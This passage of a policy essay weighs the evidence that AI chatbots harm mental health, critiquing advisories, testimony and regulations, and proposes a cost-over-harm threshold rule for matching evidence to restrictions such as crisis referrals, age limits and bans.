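That recommendation is well supported, because it depends on a lack of good evidence of benefit rather than on proof of harm, and general assistants do lack such evidence. The advisory also makes claims about harm, but some of its 78 references are a poor match for those claims.

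| Claim in the advisory | What the association cites |
|---|---|
| Using chatbots and wellness apps for mental health can harm it | A 2022 article on a quality standard for apps, and two general reviews of AI in mental health care |
| Chatbots can foster unhealthy dependence | A survey of students that reports reduced loneliness and suicidal thinking, and a study of harms from dependence on Replika |
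| Flattering replies can reinforce delusions | Two preprints, one by Dohnány and colleagues and one titled *Delusions by design?* |
| Flattering chatbots can make attitudes more extreme | A preprint that tested this, and a paper by Sharma and colleagues on why models flatter |

The claim about delusions relies only on the two preprints. The association cites the first in five places and the second in three, which makes the support look broader than it is. Dohnány and colleagues tested their mechanism only on simulated users, so their paper can support "might reinforce" but can't show that chatbots have done this to patients. The Danish and Vanderbilt record studies are better evidence but came out after the advisory.

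The student survey is an odd choice to support a claim about dependence. Its 1,006 participants used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study of Replika harms fits the claim much better, but it was a qualitative analysis of users' posts, so it can show that some people became dependent but not how many.

The advisory also changes the meaning of one statistic. The association writes that 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. The survey behind this figure, by the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that a third of the teenagers who used AI companions had at some point discussed something serious with one instead of a person. A teenager who has done this once may still prefer talking to people.

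The association is more cautious about benefits. It describes the research on purpose-built apps as preliminary, warns that the findings don't extend to general assistants, and notes the lack of large, high-quality trials. But the evidence it cites for better relationships is a 2016 trial of a web-based programme for couples. The programme came years before chatbots built on large language models, so the trial can't show how those chatbots affect relationships.

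The proposed remedies need evidence too. The advisory recommends that developers reduce dependence by reminding users to take breaks, limiting the chatbot's memory and making it seem less human. It cites a review of ethical challenges, which did not test these changes. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some support for making chatbots seem less human, since people with the colder versions felt less sad when conversations ended. But their emotional health after a month was no better, and limiting memory could cause harm, for example if a chatbot has no record that a user was suicidal last week.

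The advisory is much stronger than California's law as a source of future evidence. It calls for randomised trials that compare chatbots with established treatments instead of waiting lists, and for long follow-up. It also recommends that policymakers require companies to give independent researchers access to data. Its most practical suggestion may be that clinicians ask patients about their chatbot use. If clinicians ask every patient and record the answers, later searches of medical records will miss fewer cases and include patients whose use did them no harm.

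### The comparison with social media

Speaking for the American Psychological Association as its chief of psychology, Prinstein (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act." He argued that decades of research on child development already identify the risks, and that the country must not repeat the mistakes it made with social media.

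The developmental research is a good reason to worry about young children. It shows that they need responsive adults, and a talking toy might replace some of that contact, but the research doesn't establish whether it does. Prinstein describes the consequences of chatbots interfering with a toddler's attachment to caregivers as "unknown, but likely damaging". His argument is a framework in the sense used earlier, because its first links are well tested but its last is untested.

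He acknowledges in a footnote that several of the newer papers he cites are preprints or preliminary data. His figures for adolescents' use of generative AI come from an unpublished manuscript.

Other figures need more care. Prinstein states that almost half of all young children rely on AI daily, but on the next page describes the figure as the share who use voice assistants daily. Asking a speaker to play a song is very different from confiding in an AI companion. Huang and colleagues' study of adolescents has a similar problem, since most of its participants were probably thinking of voice assistants.

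The references for the social media comparison don't fit it well either. Prinstein argues that a lack of regulation allowed platforms designed for data mining to harm vulnerable young people. He cites a 2014 review of sexual and aggressive risks online and a 2008 article on online predators, which was published before Instagram launched. The harms they describe are real, but they come from other people rather than from the design of the platforms.

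California's legislators also compare chatbots to social media, according to Government Technology, a magazine about public-sector IT. The comparison shows that policy can arrive too late to protect a generation of users, but not that chatbots are harmful. Research on social media is also a reason not to assume large effects, since people who gave up Facebook felt only slightly better.

Other witnesses put more weight on filling gaps in the evidence. John Torous, a psychiatrist and co-author of the scoping review by Diel and colleagues, urged Congress to fund long-term studies of benefits and dangers. Harvard Medicine reports that he also wants companies to have incentives to share information securely with regulators and researchers. He believes some people clearly should not use chatbots, just as people at high risk of schizophrenia should avoid cannabis. The comparison is plausible, but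 studies have followed cannabis users and non-users for years, and nobody has yet done this for chatbots and psychosis.

### Other regulators

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Like California's, it requires companies to remind users that the companion isn't human and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require them to report any data.

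Illinois went further in August 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering therapy through AI, although licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as paperwork. A prohibition needs different evidence from a crisis protocol, because legislators would want to know whether people do worse with a therapy chatbot than with the alternative, which for many is no therapy. The existing trials are too weak to prove that therapy chatbots work, and they don't show that removing them makes people better off.

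Italy acted before any American state. In February 2023, its data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority relied on press reports and on tests in which the app gave children unsuitable replies. Such tests resemble a vignette study. They were enough to justify the order because they showed that the app lacked a working age check, and a regulator can order a company to fix that without knowing how many children it has affected.

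In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children. The commission can compel answers, so it may obtain internal studies that academics cannot. The public may wait a long time for the findings. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

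In November 2025, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, including what evidence makers should provide before and after sale. Strict rules could lead to good trials, but they would apply only to products that their makers present as medical devices. They would not cover ChatGPT or Character.AI, no matter how many people use those products as therapists.

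### The "public health emergency"

The World Health Organization has used more measured language. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a WHO collaborating centre in the Netherlands ran a workshop of more than 30 specialists in January 2026. The specialists recommended that governments recognise generative AI use as a public mental health *concern*, include general assistants as well as therapy products in their response, and track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Such tracking would be valuable, but researchers first need a dependence scale checked against clinical judgment.

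The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced that psychologists and civil society leaders had met at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026. The coalition had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. According to SmarterArticles, Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation and partner in the event, said, "We are in a public health emergency." She added that not even the companies understood the psychological damage their products could cause.

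This was one speaker's opinion, not a finding of the conference or a declaration by a health authority. Her second remark also weakens the first, because if nobody understands the damage, nobody knows whether it is large enough to be an emergency. Widespread use and a lack of data are good reasons to do the research quickly, but they aren't evidence of what the results will be.

Participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research:

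- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotions and identity
- overreliance and dependence
- knowledge and information
- the development of children and adolescents

These areas are topics, not study designs, so a one-off survey of lonely chatbot users would fit the third as well as a trial with a proper comparison condition would. In a July 2026 position paper in The Lancet Psychiatry, Linardon and colleagues were more specific about evidence, at least for AI in mental health care, and called for comparative trials and standardised safety testing. The coalition's action plan does include shared research infrastructure and a literature review that the coalition will keep updating. The review will be more useful if it also covers studies that find benefits or no effect, which Diel and colleagues largely left out of their map of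 harms.

The coalition has close ties to campaigners. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced its launch in February, when it was called the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. A month earlier, Fairplay and more than 70 other organisations had published a model chatbot bill. The coalition describes its literature review as a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy, and it plans to coordinate public relations support for research teams. Its research calls for the same scrutiny as a company's study of its own chatbot, though these ties don't make the research wrong. Preregistered trials, with a commitment to publish whatever they find, would address most of the concern.

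Prinstein gave the Senate testimony, was a staff consultant on the psychologists' advisory and helped found the coalition, so the same warning from all three sources shouldn't count as three independent judgments.

One of the coalition's first projects invites adults to submit anonymous stories about significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships that they have noticed in themselves or someone they know after prolonged use of a chatbot. Like case reports, these stories may suggest mechanisms to test and warning signs to look for, but they can't show how common such changes are.

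Prinstein's survey of more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one US state avoids part of this problem because it also includes pupils who don't use chatbots. More than half already used them, and two to four children in every classroom (8% to 16% of a class of 25) said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Researchers would have to follow the same children over time to learn whether those pupils had few friends before they started using a chatbot or lost them afterwards.

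The coalition's backers know that much of the data they need belongs to companies. The Center for Humane Technology, one of those backers, has asked researchers which data would help them most and plans to use the answers to design open infrastructure for sharing data.

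## How policymakers should weigh incomplete evidence

When policymakers regulate chatbots, they can mistakenly restrict something harmless or useful, or permit something harmful. Demanding more proof before acting makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely, so no standard of proof protects against both. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

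Doctors face the same problem, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. But she would want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, because the treatment is so toxic. How much evidence she needs depends on how much harm would come from treating unnecessarily and from failing to treat.

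### A rule for acting under uncertainty

A measure is worth taking when

probability that the harm is real × harm the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

Dividing both sides by the preventable harm gives the lowest probability that justifies the measure:

threshold = cost / preventable harm

Suppose a measure would prevent 20 units of harm if chatbots cause that harm. A unit can be anything, such as one person's year of severe loneliness, as long as we count the measure's downsides in the same unit. If the downsides total 1 unit, the threshold probability for acting is 1/20, or 5%. If they total 12, the threshold is 12/20, or 60%. At exactly 60%, acting has a certain downside of 12 units and doing nothing leads to 0.6 × 20 = 12 units of harm on average, so the two options are equally good.

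This is a simple version of a model that Pauker and Kassirer developed for medical treatment. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the full model. Under this model, someone who sees a 30% chance of harm can consistently support the first measure and oppose the second. A legislator can also vote for a cheap safeguard while believing that the harm is probably not real.

People often misapply the rule by counting all the harm that chatbots might do instead of only the harm that the measure would prevent. They also tend to leave out the benefits that the measure would remove. If a ban would take away a chatbot that relieves 10 units of distress, those 10 units count against the ban. Claims of benefit are uncertain too, so if there is only a 50% chance that the relief is real, we should count 5 units.

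### Referrals, reminders, age limits and bans

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the rule works for four common proposals.

| Measure | Harm prevented if the claim is true | Cost, including lost benefits | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring users in crisis to a helpline | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Reminding users to take a break | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |
| An age limit on companion chatbots | 15 | 6 | 40% |
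| A ban on companion chatbots for everyone | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Crisis referrals are the easiest to justify, because an unnecessary helpline number is a small nuisance compared with a death. The rule also helps determine how a company should respond to each alarm. The hypothetical psychosis detector described earlier was right in only 39% of its alarms. That is accurate enough to justify suggesting professional help if the threshold is 5%, but not sending the police to someone's home if a mistaken visit does so much damage that the threshold is 60%. Referrals do more harm when the chatbot also ends the conversation, since some users may have nobody else to talk to.

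Break reminders cost the least of the four measures, but they need more evidence than referrals because they may prevent so little harm. None of the trials described so far tested them. There is some evidence about the other common reminder, that the chatbot isn't human. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Users felt guilt, obligation and grief over their chatbots even though they knew the chatbots were artificial. The posts can't show whether a reminder would help someone else, but they are a reason not to expect much from one.

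An age limit has larger drawbacks. In the same posts, users described comfort, a chance to explore their identity and practice for real relationships, as well as dependence and trouble at school. A policymaker who counts the harms in these posts should count the benefits too. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share of young people using chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to one in five within a year. As use grows, an age limit would deprive more young people of any benefit and protect more of them from any harm.

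Evasion can also remove the justification for an age limit. Suppose the limit's drawbacks total 6 units, 4 from lost benefits and 2 from checking everyone's age. If only one teenager in five obeys, the limit prevents 3 units of harm instead of 15. The lost benefits shrink to 0.8 units, but the burden of the checks stays at 2. The threshold therefore rises from 40% (6/15) to 93% (2.8/3).

Evasion on this scale is realistic. Australia began requiring social media platforms to block account holders under 16 in December 2025. Researchers questioned 408 adolescents before the change and three months after, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or accounts belonging to friends or family. Enforcement may improve, and the researchers say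 the full effect could take years to emerge.

Some proposals try to reduce the downsides of restrictions by narrowing them. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends parental controls over bans because families differ. Such controls don't affect other users, but protect only children whose parents turn them on. *Frictionless Love* (2026) suggests stricter requirements for riskier kinds of companion, such as romantic ones. Its evidence comes from 248,830 Reddit posts, which are a reasonable guide to which companions to test first but weak grounds for choosing which to restrict.

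Banning a chatbot for everyone needs the most evidence because it takes the chatbot away from people who are doing well with it. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 22% of adults have used chatbots for mental health advice. That figure shows how many people a ban on such advice would affect, though not whether the advice helped them, and nobody has established what these people would do instead.

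### Where the rule runs out

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a ban. Someone who strongly values adults' freedom to talk to whatever they like may rate the loss from a ban at 18 units instead of 12, which raises the threshold from 60% to 90%. No trial can show which valuation is right, but if legislators state theirs, their opponents can see whether the disagreement is about values or evidence.

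Nobody knows the probabilities either, but a policymaker can often manage with a range. Suppose well-informed people put the chance that each harm in the table is real at anywhere between 10% and 50%. All of them should accept crisis referrals, which are justified if the chance is at least 5%, and reject the general ban, which requires at least 60%. They only need to debate reminders and the age limit.

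The rule also adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. A ban could slightly improve the lives of millions of people while taking away a few thousand people's only confidant. Permitting everything can be just as unfair if it harms a small number of people prone to psychosis for everyone else's convenience. Policymakers can sometimes reduce the unfairness, for example by funding human support for people who would lose a chatbot. When they can't, they have to decide how much extra weight to give the people who are worst off.

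### How much proof to demand

Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that research on technology is too slow to protect the public. The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, describes the problem as a cycle. Companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to outside scientists, who lack the money and data to produce strong causal evidence in time. Governments then struggle to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research.

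Orben and Matias propose a system of "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, members of the public or people affected by a technology would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies. The panels would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests.

The lower threshold applies to testing a remedy, not to banning a product on thin evidence. A test is usually inexpensive and easy to stop, so the decision rule supports it even when the probability of harm is low. The penalty for obstruction is more debatable. Secrecy is some evidence of harm, because a company with reassuring data has a good reason to publish it, but companies also withhold conversations to protect their users' privacy. The stronger argument for the penalty is that companies can currently profit from ignorance, and this system would instead put them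 at a disadvantage for it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make a similar argument about AI in general. They point out that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels called for more research as a way to delay regulation. They object mainly to postponing rules that would make companies more transparent, since those rules produce the missing evidence. They criticise Bommasani and colleagues, who want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". The two positions are closer than they sound, because a duty to disclose data commits a government to far less than a ban does.

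Østergaard, who led the Danish study of patient records, argues in a statement from Aarhus University that there is already enough evidence for central regulation, although he accepts that a causal link is difficult to prove. These views are consistent, because outside supervision can be justified without proof that chatbots cause psychosis. The 38 patients his team identified are a good reason to have someone independent check how chatbots respond to delusional users, but they don't help a regulator choose between a warning, an age limit and a ban, because the study didn't test any of these remedies.

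Others want companies to prove more before selling a product. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes regulating AI companions with the tools governments use for drugs and medical devices, whose makers must show that their products are safe and effective. This would reverse the burden of proof, so doubt would lead to restriction instead of permission. That is reasonable for a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but if regulators demanded long trials of every companion, a model might be obsolete before its testing ended. Researchers at TU Dresden recommend mandatory risk assessments before a product enters the market. An assessment could consist of scripted tests that take days, so requiring one would need much weaker evidence of harm than requiring a long trial.

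The researchers best known for scepticism about technology panics don't oppose all regulation. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), including senior author Andrew Przybylski, object to blanket legal limits on age, features or time, but want flexible, targeted rules. The University of Oxford (2025) announced the paper with a call for "active steps now". Ophir and colleagues, who criticised the MIT–OpenAI trial, warn in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* against premature alarm about "AI addiction", but also write that a lack of clear evidence of harm should not be mistaken for evidence of safety.

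### What the social media debate teaches

Both camps appeal to the history of social media. Østergaard says governments took 20 years to start regulating it and fears they will repeat the delay with chatbots. After Babel, the newsletter of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch, makes the same case about AI companions. Mansfield and colleagues point instead to exaggerated claims and ineffective laws. Both arguments depend on whether social media seriously harmed adolescents, which researchers still dispute.

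*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) examines how three American bodies weighed incomplete evidence. The Surgeon General's Office recommended limiting children's access to social media, the National Academies cautioned against measures for the whole population, and the American Psychological Association recommended changes to platforms' design. Their reports cited similar kinds of studies, but of the 617 journal articles cited, only four appeared in all three reports.

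That is less than 1%, though the percentage makes the disagreement about sources look larger than it is. The National Academies cited 527 articles and the Surgeon General cited only 64, so all three could have shared at most 64. The four they shared are about 6% of that maximum, which is still low.

The Surgeon General found too little evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. The National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level. Both findings can be true. The two bodies differed over what to do when neither harm nor safety has been proved, and more surveys would not have resolved that.

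Some lessons hold whichever side is right about social media:

- Study something specific. Of the 355 articles on social media effects in those reports, 82% dealt with general use or screen time instead of a particular platform, and only 17% used methods that could plausibly support a causal claim. "Hours with AI" would be just as uninformative, because it combines homework with romance.
- Expect time limits to disappoint. Mansfield and colleagues describe a South Korean law that kept under-16s off online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 to 2021, apparently with no effect. They also cite a study suggesting that China's limit of three hours of games a week did not reduce heavy play.
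- Check the references. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that the psychologists' association had supported a claim about endless scrolling with a study of self-control in Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media.
- Allow for effects on whole groups. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, discuss why trials on individuals can give the wrong answer about a social system. One teenager who leaves Instagram loses touch with her friends, but if they all leave together they may see more of one another. Similarly, a pupil who never uses a chatbot could become lonelier because her classmates do.

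After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* combines several kinds of evidence, including surveys of parents and messages from company insiders, as a lawyer would in court. Policymakers should do this too, but weak kinds of evidence strengthen each other only when they could be wrong for different reasons. Parents and doctors who have read the same alarming headlines don't provide independent confirmation. An insider's message is valuable because it may reveal what a company knew.

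Policymakers can't infer the size of chatbots' effects from the debate over social media. People who gave up Facebook felt only slightly better, but chatbots reply to each user individually at any hour, which Facebook did not do. Chatbots might be more or less harmful than social media, or more harmful to some people and helpful to others.

### Measures that also produce evidence

Policymakers can estimate how much evidence is worth. Take the ban that costs 12 units and might prevent 20, and suppose there is a 50% chance that the harm is real. Imposing the ban now would lose 2 units on average (0.5 × 20 − 12), so it is better not to. If a perfect study could settle the question first, policymakers would impose the ban only if the harm was real. That would gain 8 units half the time and nothing otherwise, so the study is worth at most 4 units.

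Waiting reduces this value. If the ban's costs and benefits are spread evenly over ten years and the study takes one year, the gain falls to 3.6 units. Real studies are imperfect, so the true value is lower, but it may easily exceed the cost of the research. A measure that protects people while producing evidence avoids some of the wait.

#### Staged introduction

A regulator could have companies introduce break reminders for a random third of users in January, another third in April and everyone else in July. Until July, researchers could compare people who have the reminders with people who don't. If the law would not otherwise have taken effect until July, the experiment would not make anyone wait longer for the reminders. With about 6,300 people in each group answering a loneliness questionnaire, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations.

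Introducing a measure in stages makes sense when it could backfire. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes that chatbots should prompt users to share their worries with a friend or relative, and that regulators should limit what chatbots remember from earlier emotional conversations. Either change might reduce dependence or make a lonely person feel rejected. Companies should not stage a fix for replies that encourage suicide, because every user needs that protection immediately.

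#### Access to company data

Companies rarely share their data with independent researchers. Mansfield and colleagues cite an exception, in which researchers worked with games companies, including Nintendo of America, and found no meaningful relationship between time spent playing and wellbeing over time. They add that such collaborations are slow and unstable and tend to exclude children. Companies can also choose which researchers they work with. Przybylski and another member of the team disclose that they were contributing to a project with Meta, which had no power of approval over it.

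A legal right of access to company data would make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill. Users could also donate their data by requesting a copy of their own records, as British and Californian law allows, and passing it to researchers. Donors may not be typical users. Their conversations may also contain other people's secrets, so researchers would need strict privacy rules.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* also proposes mandatory independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with more loneliness and less human contact. As proposed, these audits would look only for correlations, so although they would be larger than one-off surveys, they would be no better at showing whether heavy use causes these problems. Auditors could learn more by also analysing the effects of features that companies had introduced to randomly chosen users.

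#### Incident reports with denominators

Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harm from technology, much as drivers report faults in cars. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* argues that people who experience such harms feel dismissed when scientists ask them to wait for more evidence. A registry makes their reports useful before anyone can prove the cause.

To interpret these reports, policymakers need a denominator, the number of people who could have suffered the harm. Suppose a registry receives 60 reports of delusions involving one chatbot and 30 involving another. If the first has 100 million users and the second has 10 million, the rates are 0.6 and 3 reports per million users, so the second looks five times as worrying despite having fewer reports. Companies should therefore have to disclose how many users they have by age, model version and hours of use.

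Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* compares the present situation to the early reports of birth defects from thalidomide, which came before formal studies and led to modern drug monitoring. The example is a good reason to collect reports, but it is selective because people remember the early warnings that turned out to be right.

#### Rules that expire unless renewed

An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken rule, but it doesn't by itself produce knowledge. California's Senate Bill 867 would ban toys containing companion chatbots until 2031. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, predicts that the state would know little more in 2031 than it does now. He cites a talking teddy bear that told a child where to find knives and matches. After consumer researchers published their tests, the company withdrew the toy and ran a safety audit.

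A four-year ban on such toys might protect some children even if it produces no new evidence. It would be more useful if legislators also funded supervised studies of the toys and decided in advance which results would justify renewing the ban. They also have to decide what happens if the evidence is still unclear in 2031. The choice between automatic expiry, which favours the companies, and automatic renewal, which favours the regulator, should depend on whether it would do more harm to end a needed ban or to extend an unnecessary one.

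### Matching evidence to measures

The table shows what each kind of evidence can usually support on its own. A very severe harm or a very cheap measure can justify going further than the table indicates.

| Evidence | Measures it can support | Measures that need more |
|---|---|---|
| A framework or expert argument | Research funding, requests for company data | Any restriction on users |
| Scripted tests or transcripts showing dangerous replies | Orders to fix the fault, crisis referrals, repeat testing | Age limits and bans |
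| Case reports and press reports | Incident registries, questions from doctors about chatbot use, cautious warnings to similar patients | Claims about how common the harm is, and rules based on them |
| A one-off survey | Offers of support to lonely users, recruitment for trials | Limits on use |
| A well-made panel study | Cheap, temporary safeguards introduced in stages | Permanent limits on use |
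| A randomised trial of two chatbot designs | Rules about that design feature | A ban on chatbots of both designs |
| Randomised trials of having a chatbot against realistic alternatives | Advice on use, and limits for the groups studied if the harm outweighs the benefit | Limits for groups the trials left out |
| Rates of rare harms among users and similar non-users | Strong warnings, restrictions for people at high risk | A general ban, unless the harm outweighs the benefits to everyone else |
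| An evaluation of the measure itself | Renewal, extension or repeal | Extension to very different products or users |
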